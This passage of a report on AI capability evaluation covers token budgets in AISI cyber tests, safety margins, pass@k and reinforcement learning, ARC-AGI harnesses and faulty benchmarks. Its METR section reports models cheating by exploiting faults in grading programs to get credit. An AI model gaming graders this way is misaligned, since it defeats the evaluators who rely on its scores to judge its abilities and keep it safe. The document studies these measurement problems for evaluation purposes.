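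In cybersecurity the effect was even larger. AISI tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, where an attack takes up to 32 steps. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. This required no particular technical skill from the person running the model. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the larger network rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6.

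In another set of cybersecurity tests, AISI found that newer models also gain more from additional tokens. A token budget chosen by testing last year's models may therefore be too low for this year's.

Extra tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models stopped improving within the standard token budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. AISI found that more computation helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written, and very little when feedback is missing or delayed.

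An agent also needs more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer, even in the successful attempts that use the fewest tokens. A token limit can therefore be mistaken for a limit on the length of task a model can do. If a one-hour task takes a million tokens and a ten-hour task takes ten million, a model limited to five million tokens will fail ten-hour tasks however capable it is.

AISI recently reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment. The model got stuck on the ordinary computer systems that came first, so AISI did not conclude that it was bad at attacking the control equipment. Its performance on these simulations was also still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens.

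### From a lower bound to a safety judgement

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how dangerous it could become in other people's hands, but tests show only what the testers got it to do. Evaluators usually add a safety margin to allow for this gap, so that precautions start before a model has demonstrated the dangerous ability.

METR's example evaluation protocol recommends a margin large enough to cover improvements that could be made after the test, either by the developer before the next round of tests or by outsiders, especially if someone steals the model's weights. Davidson and colleagues suggest using the best available techniques in the test and then lowering the score that triggers precautions. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and treated the danger threshold as reached if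 the model passed half the tasks.

The size of the margin is hard to choose. METR ran its GPT-4 experiments partly to help with this choice, and its own efforts added 8 percentage points. AISI later reported an improvement of up to 59%, but on different tasks and measured differently, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, AISI's improvement required only a larger token budget, and a margin based on METR's result might not have covered it. Basing a margin on past techniques also means assuming that future ones will help by similar amounts.

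A margin is more informative if the evaluators also state how hard they tried to elicit the ability. METR (2024) designed its protocol for a small team with a budget of a few million dollars. A failure under those conditions is evidence about what a group with similar resources could do, but much weaker evidence about a government with a hundred times the money or a larger group of hobbyists who share what they find.

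AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* uses such experiments to estimate what different kinds of malicious user could achieve, given their skill with elicitation techniques, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. Under the definition of a capability limit, each kind of user has a different budget, so the same model may be able to help one but not another.

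AISI also gives its researchers a checklist. They have to choose a baseline for comparison, run a pilot study, prevent test answers from leaking into the prompts or training data, fix obvious failures, and try every prompting technique that could improve the result. They report both successful and unsuccessful attempts. These records are especially useful for judging claims that a model cannot do something.

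Some developers promise similar efforts in their safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one policy that commits the company to using prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools to avoid underestimating a model, but only if preliminary tests cannot rule out a hazardous ability. If those first tests involve little elicitation, a hidden ability could go unnoticed and the model would never undergo the more thorough tests. The review also criticises the policy for having outside experts give the company information about its test methods rather than check that the methods are sound.

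A forecast could replace some of the guesswork about margins. AISI thinks elicitation experiments might be an inexpensive way to predict what later models will do, since the best result testers can get from a current model may resemble the ordinary performance of a future one. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel started from compute-equivalent gains and tried to project how much more post-training techniques would add. They describe their work as incomplete and partly guesswork.

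Evaluators cannot simply multiply the gains from different techniques to estimate their combined effect. If chain-of-thought prompting improves performance as much as a 9-fold increase in training compute, and choosing the best of 100 answers as much as a 26-fold increase, the two together would match a 234-fold increase if their effects were independent. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the combined gain is usually much smaller, because techniques that help with the same task tend to have diminishing returns, but they found too few experiments to estimate it. They also could not establish whether the total gain has a ceiling. Without a known ceiling, a developer can defend a margin for these gains as reasonable for the next few months, but not as large enough to cover everything that people will ever get the model to do.

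## Repeated sampling: whether training adds abilities or makes them likelier

The simplest way to get better results from a model is to ask it the same question again. A model usually chooses tokens partly at random, so it may fail once and succeed on a later attempt. Researchers have used this method, called repeated sampling, to study whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more often.

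### Counting successes and failures

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) used it to test Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems with one sample per problem, and 70.2% with 100.

Drawing just k answers per problem gives a noisy estimate. It is better to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and calculate what share of all possible batches of k would contain at least one of them:

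pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one of 200 answers is correct, a random batch of 50 includes it a quarter of the time, so the estimate of pass@50 is 25%. A more obvious method is to treat 1/200 as the true success rate and calculate 1 − (1 − 0.005)^50. This gives 22%, and on average it underestimates pass@k.

Testers can easily miss an ability that a model rarely shows. If a model succeeds on 0.1% of attempts, a tester who draws 100 answers has about a 90% chance of seeing no success, and one who draws 1,000 has about a 37% chance.

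If no answer is correct, the formula gives zero for every k, but the true rate p may be higher. The largest rate that would still produce n independent failures in a row 5% of the time satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n. A tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3% after 100 failures, or below about 0.3% after 1,000.

This bound applies only to the prompt and settings that the tester used. One important setting is temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. At a temperature of zero, the model normally gives the same answer every time, so 1,000 attempts reveal little more than one. For one small model, OpenAI's researchers found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for single attempts and 0.8 for batches of 100, because more varied answers are more likely to include a correct one. They also used top-p sampling, set to keep only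 the most likely tokens that together had 95% of the probability at each step and discard the rest. An answer that needs a discarded token can never appear under that setting, however many samples the tester draws.

Pass@k also overstates what users can get from a model if they can't reliably recognise a correct answer. A version of Codex with extra training produced at least one correct program for 77.5% of the problems when it was sampled 100 times on each. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the choice was correct for only 44.5% of the problems.

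### Where the base model overtakes the trained one

The reinforcement learning used to train reasoning models usually relies on problems whose answers a program can check. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether this training lets a model solve problems that its base model, the version before reinforcement learning, could not.

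For mathematics, they compared Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen2.5, from 7 to 32 billion parameters, with versions that other groups had trained in this way. They used six sets of problems, from school exercises to olympiad questions, and drew 128 or 1,024 answers per problem, depending on the set. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on mathematics with images, starting from models that had already learned to follow instructions.

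The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at k = 128.

An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems on 5% of attempts, and training raises this to 50% for eight of them but lowers it to zero for the other two. On single attempts, the trained model scores 40% and the base model 5%. The base model overtakes the trained model at 32 attempts per problem, and at 100 attempts it scores 99% to the trained model's 80%.

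Individual problems showed a similar pattern. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, the trained model solved 20, all but one of which its starting model had also solved.

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve by reasoning. Training makes the model more efficient at reaching solutions within this limit, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. They found that the base model gave high probabilities to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems. Distillation, or fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model, did extend the limit, raising pass@k at every k they tested.

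Their more controlled experiments support narrowing better than they support a boundary. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with six different algorithms on 2,000 problems and tested it on 821 others from the same source. The base model's pass@256 was 69.1%, and the trained versions' ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%. On MATH500, a standard set of 500 problems, all six trained versions slightly beat the base model. Longer training with GRPO, a widely used algorithm, then lowered pass@256:

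| Model | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) explains why such training has trouble with problems that the base model almost never solves. GRPO compares the reward for each answer with the average for a group of answers to the same problem. If every answer in the group fails, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from that problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, this happens in more than 99% of groups of eight, the size used in the experiments above.

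### Longer training and base scores of zero

In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues published ProRL, a method that was an early challenge to the idea of a boundary. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), Mingjie Liu's group suspected that earlier experiments had trained on one subject, such as mathematics, and had stopped before the models could really explore. The group trained for longer and reported success on some tasks where the base model had scored zero. It also reported new patterns of reasoning, but acknowledged that pass@k could fall.

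A score of zero is stronger evidence of inability when it comes from more attempts. After 256 failures on one problem, the base model's success rate could still be about 1.2%. If it fails 256 times on each of 100 similar problems, its average success rate on them is probably below 0.012%. Reliable success after training would then be a very large change, whether we call it a new ability or an existing one made far more likely.

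*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a way to train a model on problems it never solves. If a program must pass every test to earn a reward, a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from. The researchers therefore gave partial credit for each test passed at first, and later rewarded only complete success. For about 450 steps the model passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. Its performance then rose suddenly, and it eventually solved nearly all problems of a type that the original model had never solved in the samples drawn. The original model's pass@k therefore poorly predicted what reinforcement learning could achieve with a better reward.

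### Right answers from bad reasoning

A large k also increases the chance of success by lucky guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses at a problem have about a 64% chance of including the right answer.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems each model solved. The base model solved seven of these and, leaving out one unclear case, gave at least one sound argument for five of the other six. The trained model did so for four of its six. The curves also crossed on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. But Wen and colleagues cite another group's model that kept its lead over the base model on recent programming problems.

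CoT-Pass@K is a stricter measure that uses the same formula as pass@k but counts an answer only if its chain of thought is also correct. If ten of 200 answers are right but only one of those ten has sound reasoning, pass@50 is about 95% and CoT-Pass@50 is 25%.

There were too many solutions to read by hand, so the researchers had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model check each one several times. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as before, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter measure up to k = 1,024 on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the base model's training data cutoff.

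The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva. The measure also depends on a fallible judge of whether the reasoning was complete as well as accurate, so a base model could fail despite reaching the right answer by a valid but abbreviated argument. The AIME results still weaken the case for a boundary, because some of the base model's correct answers at large k did not come from sound reasoning.

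### Evidence from other kinds of training

Later experiments suggest that whether reinforcement learning adds abilities depends on the training problems and the method. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found that reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the original training data had covered the task thinly and the new problems were at the edge of what the model could solve. This could explain why standard mathematics and programming tests show little gain, since base models have already seen a lot of similar material.

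*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) treats the question as depending on how many groups of answers should contain a success with the new behaviour, which can be estimated in advance. When this number was below a threshold, training reinforced what the model already tended to do, but above it the model learned the new behaviour and applied it more widely. The researchers tested this in one small artificial world, and their formula did not predict results well for training settings beyond those they had fitted it to.

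The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the starting model and the training objective. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), it raised pass@32 when applied directly to a partly trained model, but lowered it when the model had first learned from worked solutions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the objective and reports higher pass@k than the base model in most of its comparisons, even at very large k. *KARL* (2026), which trains agents to search for information, reports that the trained model did better in two attempts than the base model did in sixteen. Sixteen is a small k, however, since the curves in the original study often crossed only at much larger values.

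Other recent results agree with Yue and colleagues. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) separates problems that a model newly solves from those it solves more reliably or has learned to finish within the token limit. It counts a problem as new only if the base model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. Eight failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%, so this test can count problems as new that the base model could sometimes solve. Even so, the paper concludes that training rarely extends what a model can solve. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

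Cai and colleagues report some of the largest gains, but they combined reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Across five models, 226 of 538 unsolved test problems became solvable. The total number unsolved fell only to 350, which implies that 38 previously solvable problems became unsolved.

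Because the training used a stronger model's solutions, it was partly distillation, which Yue and colleagues had already found to work. The base scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five starting models was the DeepSeek model that Wen and colleagues trusted to judge mathematical reasoning, yet it solved only 16.7% of AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. The test settings may have lowered its score, in which case it could already solve some of the 226 problems before training.

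### One long chain or many short ones

Taking more samples cannot always make up for too little reasoning in each one. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) studied a task in which a model reads a list of connections between points and must say which of two destinations a starting point leads to, so guessing is right half the time.

In the simplest version, the points form two separate paths with their labels shuffled. The researchers treat each step of a chain of thought as looking up the neighbours of one point. For paths of length 100, they prove that 99 lookups always give the right answer, while 49 or fewer give exactly a 50% chance of being right. A majority vote among any number of independent chains with 49 lookups each still has only a 50% chance, because none of the chains contains information about the answer.

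They also prove, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that a transformer can solve the task with one chain whose length is polynomial in the number of points, but not with a majority vote over polynomially many chains of fixed length. The vote only adds a count to what the chains compute, so the whole procedure stays within TC0, the complexity class that limits a single forward pass.

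The exponential gap appears in a version of the task with junctions, where a model can take a short route, a long one or a dead end. Small transformers trained only on shortest routes chose roughly at random at each junction. At depth d, they found the shortest route with probability about 1/(3 × 4^(d−1)). At depth five this is 1 in 768, so they need about 530 samples for a 50% chance of at least one success, and each extra level quadruples that number. A network trained to explore and backtrack solved the same task with a single longer chain.

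Three existing 32-billion-parameter models showed a similar pattern. They needed roughly 1,000 tokens of reasoning before they did noticeably better than guessing, and voting helped only after that. Mirtaheri and colleagues caution that their results cover only this type of task, and that once the chains are long enough, taking more samples can improve results with less compute than lengthening the chains further.

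They also trained a small network on its own correct solutions, a simple form of reinforcement learning. After four rounds, its success rate at depth three rose from 21% to 92%, and its chains grew longer as it learned to recover from wrong turns. It had occasionally recovered from them before training, so training made an existing behaviour more likely. But on a task with many junctions, a model that keeps searching can solve problems that no practical number of short attempts would solve.

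### Pass@k as an upper bound

If the successes are genuine, a base model's pass@k is a lower bound on what the model can do with k attempts and a reliable checker. It is not an upper bound, since a different prompt, temperature or token limit might give a higher score. No finite k can mark an absolute boundary either. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* points out that a language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability above zero, so the useful question is what a model can reach with a given amount of computation.

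Pass@k is at best a rule of thumb for the limit on what particular training methods can produce. Training can also draw on far more attempts than a test does. Suppose a useful tactic appears in one answer in 10,000, whatever the problem. Someone who samples 256 answers to one problem will miss it 97% of the time. The 450-step training run in the table generated about 460,000 answers, which would include the tactic about 46 times. Each success could make the model more likely to use the tactic on other problems.

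For a developer worried about a dangerous ability, a high pass@k is therefore more informative than a low one. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* found that models with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k after it. If a model shows an ability once in 256 attempts, further training might make it routine. But 256 failures are weak evidence that training could not produce the ability.

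## ARC-AGI: a test built to show a limit, and how the apparatus moves the score

More samples and more training help most with problems like those a model has already practised. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI, that a model could not have practised. Language models did badly on it for five years, and Chollet took their scores as evidence of a limit on such models.

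### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet separates skill at a task from the ability to acquire new skills. A system can be skilled because its designer built in the right knowledge or because it practised an enormous amount. He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills. A learner that reaches a given level of skill counts as more intelligent if it began with less built-in knowledge, had less experience and had to generalise further from that experience. If a person needs 20 rounds to play an unfamiliar card game well and a program needs 20 million to play equally well, the person is far more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal.

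The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects to the test itself, because a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure only aptitude for those puzzles.

Chollet called language models a dead end on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a podcast interview, recounted in Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded in 2024 and which now runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) makes the more exact claim that base language models, meaning those that do not reason at length before answering,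 can only recall and blend patterns from their training data, so they fail at new tasks, even elementary ones.

### One task from each version

In a version 1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In a typical task, the first grid contains green outlines, and the second is the same except that every enclosed area is yellow. People take about 30 seconds on average and need only basic ideas such as objects and shapes.

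Version 2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules. For example, a task might include a key in which shapes with one, two or three holes have different colours, and the test-taker must count the holes in other shapes to recolour them. A task takes about 300 seconds on average. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable.

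Version 3 consists of 135 small games. The player gets no instructions about what the buttons do or what counts as winning. In the game cd82, described in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the player has to turn a bucket the right way and then dip it in paint to reproduce a target picture.

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game has some human solvers, not that a typical person solves them all. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it, which is a demanding standard because it leaves out everyone who got stuck.

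If the human baseline is h actions and the model takes a actions, the model scores (h/a)² for the level, with a cap slightly above 100%. Later levels count for more, so the first level of a five-level game contributes only 1/15 of the score. ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions. A model that finished the first level of every such game just before the cutoff would score 0.04/15, or about 0.27%. A model can therefore make some progress in every game and still score near zero, and a model that goes from slow to efficient play will seem to improve very suddenly.

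### What changed when the scores rose

The table gives the main results. Competition entries faced a fully private set of tasks, while ARC Prize tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set, which it has to send to the developers' servers.

| Version | Date | System | Score | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2020 | Competition winner | About 20% | Search through combinations of hand-written operations |
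| 1 | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% | A much larger language model than GPT-3, which scored 0% |
| 1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% | Training on each puzzle at test time |
| 1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 (preview) | 75.7%; 87.5% with 172 times the compute | Long chains of thought |
| 2 | May 2025 | Best systems | About 3% | Harder puzzles |
| 2 | Late 2025 | Nvidia's NVARC, competition winner | 24% | Artificial practice puzzles and test-time training |
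| 2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | Newer reasoning models |
| 3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Games instead of puzzles |
| 3 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Newer model |
| 3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Newer model |
| 3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | Newer model; the higher score also used different software |

In test-time training, a system adjusts its weights on a puzzle's examples before it answers. It therefore learns directly from a handful of examples, which is what Chollet wanted to test. The o3 result was a bigger surprise because o3 was a language model, trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* credits it with an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had never shown. Chollet wrote that everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change (quoted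 in Willison, 2024).

The score needs qualifying because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles and the runs were expensive. According to Willison, the cheaper setting cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. ARC Prize had no price for the other setting, but if cost rose in line with compute, the same puzzles would have cost more than $1.1 million. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on these tests differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of intelligence if intelligence is efficiency.

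ARC Prize concluded that reasoning at test time had given language models their first real ability to handle novelty. It kept its older claim for base models, but that claim no longer covers the reasoning models that leading developers sell. Base models still did poorly on version 1 in March 2026, which is consistent with the theorems on chain of thought, since a model without one has much less computation available.

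ARC Prize attributed the rise in version 2 scores partly to better reasoning and partly to overfitting, meaning here that models had practised on very similar puzzles. A developer can have a model generate puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times. As evidence, ARC Prize cited Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, correctly matching 3 to green and 6 to magenta, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. The model had almost certainly seen ARC data, but this does not show how much the exposure raised its score, because knowing the colour code helps little with finding a new rule.

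ARC Prize then restated the limit, arguing that reasoning models succeed where their training covers the subject well and a program can check the answers, while human reasoning has no such restriction. Version 3 was meant to expose the remaining gap. *ARC Prize 2025*, the foundation's report on its previous competition, describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". A very low score at launch is therefore partly due to how the designers chose the tasks, and only later results can test the claim of a limit.

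### Reading the early failures on version 3

In May 2026, ARC Prize examined 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. The models often identified what a button did without working out the rule behind it. They mistook new games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and sometimes completed a level without learning how the game worked. Opus finished the first level of one game on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. It kept that assumption in the second level and failed.

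Two months later, OpenAI published a different explanation for some of these failures. The score depends on the harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs, manages its memory and carries out its actions. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

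OpenAI changed two settings to match its own products. The model kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the software replaced the history with a summary when it became too long (compaction). On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens. It completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had passed the first level.

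A model that wins a level and then seems to have learned nothing may be bad at learning from success, or it may have lost the reasoning that led to the win. Replays from the old harness aren't always enough to tell which. But forgetting doesn't explain some of the failures in them, such as Opus holding on to a false theory. Even with both settings on, Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimates for the average human tester.

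#### When a harness contains the solution

ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special harnesses. It had hired researchers to build harnesses for three public games, then tested them on other games. One harness, from Duke University, let a model run Python code to search its own history. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it.

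The first result shows that Opus could read the screen and operate the controls, so its original score of zero was not a failure of perception. The second shows that a strategy designed around some games may be useless for others. ARC Prize is concerned that a test of such a system partly measures how clever the system's designers were.

Chollet, as quoted by Noqta, proposes excluding harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that every customer can use. This rule allows retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize had predicted in its launch paper that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as chain of thought had.

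### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the same day. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which visible notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra preserved the hidden reasoning between requests and compacted long histories.

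| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored higher at its lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. Reasoning effort changed the score by 45 points on the Standard harness and by about three with the adapter. This is probably because a model that loses its reasoning has to work the game out again at every move, so it benefits from thinking longer. Small differences in the table may mean little, though, because ARC Prize publishes a single run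 for each setting rather than an average.

#### The case for 62.7%

The Standard harness contains everything a player needs to solve the games, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve them under these conditions. This harness is also the only fair basis for comparing companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

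Outsiders can also read the notes a model keeps on the Standard harness. They cannot read the reasoning the adapter preserves, so it is harder to check how the model arrived at its score. Developers who choose the conditions may also rerun a test under different ones until the score improves. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by The Next Web, call this "benchmaxxing".

#### The case for 99.9%

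OpenAI trains and sells its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, so the adapter is closer to what a customer gets. It gives the model no information about the games and no tools for solving them. It is also closer to the conditions of the human test in one important respect, since the people who set the baseline could remember what they had just been thinking. The adapter also made Astra about 3.7 times faster.

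The higher figure is the relevant one for deciding whether a limit exists. A capability limit requires failure under every permitted form of elicitation, and the adapter is a general feature that any customer can switch on. Unless the budget explicitly rules out retained reasoning, the lower figure of 62.7% cannot be a ceiling on what Astra can do. The lower figure measures how well Astra copes when it has to choose what to write down, so it is more relevant to a company that plans to run the model in software that discards its reasoning.

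Much of the rise came from improvements in the models, not just the harness. On the Standard harness, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% with GPT-5.5 to 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7% with Astra. But some older models were also more capable than their official scores indicated. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, which officially scored 30.16%, completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. Among other harness makers, Strands Agents claims 99.95% for the same model and Agno claims 96.15% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are not directly comparable with the official scores, because the vendors got them with their own systems and outsiders have no access to the semi-private games.

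#### What a perfect score leaves out

ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even on games that both could solve. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. This is strong evidence that systems built on language models can learn an unfamiliar game from a little experience.

The score is weaker evidence about intelligence as Chollet defined it in 2019. Version 3 counts a player's moves, whereas his definition also accounts for what the player knew beforehand. The score leaves out both Astra's training and its computation. The 99.9% run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game they attempted, before bonuses. A tester's pay does not measure thinking either, and ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to power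 a brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent.

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It had warned from the start that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The warning is reasonable, but it means that failure on version 3 could support the claim that models have a limit, while success could not refute it.

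Other developers soon caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October 2026, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% and GPT-6.2 at 100% in November. The list omits the harness, but its 99.95% for GPT-6 is far above Astra's best Standard score, so at least that entry must come from the adapter. The test can no longer measure differences like the one described by the commentator Zvi in *AI #197*, which judged GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessor but less useful in many ways.

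### How the treatment of cheating moves a score

A scoring rule can change a result as much as a harness can. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and a model's time horizon is the length at which it succeeds half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Cheating means getting credit without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a fault in the grading program.

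The rule for scoring runs in which a model cheats can change the result. Suppose a model attempts a long task 100 times, solves it honestly in 40 runs, cheats in 30 and fails in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator excludes those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rule puts the task beyond the model's 50% horizon.

The horizon magnifies such differences because success rates tend to fall slowly as tasks get longer. If the success rate fell by ten points with each doubling of task length, raising the rate by 30 points would multiply the horizon by eight. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest.

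None of the rules is clearly right, so publishing all three figures is more informative than choosing one. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could do the work. On Harding and Sharadin's account, such a run may not be an attempt at the task, which is a reason to leave it out. But if a model cheats mainly when it is stuck, leaving those runs out removes the hardest attempts and makes the model look better than it is. METR had also warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and two of the three figures exceed that limit.

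### Questions with the wrong answer key

Faulty questions can limit the score that any model can reach honestly. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems in which models must fix faults in real software, and tests check the result. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the 138 had tests that rejected correct solutions.

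That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If those tests always rejected correct solutions, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. Someone who saw scores level off there might conclude that models had reached the limit of their programming ability.

The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores. A model that remembers the original solution can pass a faulty test by reproducing the unnecessary details the test requires. A score higher than a model could reach without having seen the solutions would therefore be evidence of memorisation. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of programming ability.

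The research institute Epoch AI found a similar issue in FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. In June 2026, it published a corrected edition that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Experts had written the problems, but the harder a problem is, the fewer people can notice that its official answer is wrong. GPT-6 Astra later scored 97.6% on the 43 problems in the corrected edition's hardest tier, and then solved the only one left that no AI had solved.

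### What to check before calling a plateau a limit

When scores stop rising, an audit has to rule out the test as the cause. It should check at least the following:

- Whether a correct answer passes. People who did not write the questions should solve those that the strongest models all miss. They should also check a sample of the questions that models get right, because an audit of failures alone will not find tests that accept wrong answers.
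- Whether the scoring rule hides progress. The evaluator should publish the number of tasks completed alongside any composite score, and recalculate the result under other defensible rules for cheating, inefficiency and partial success.
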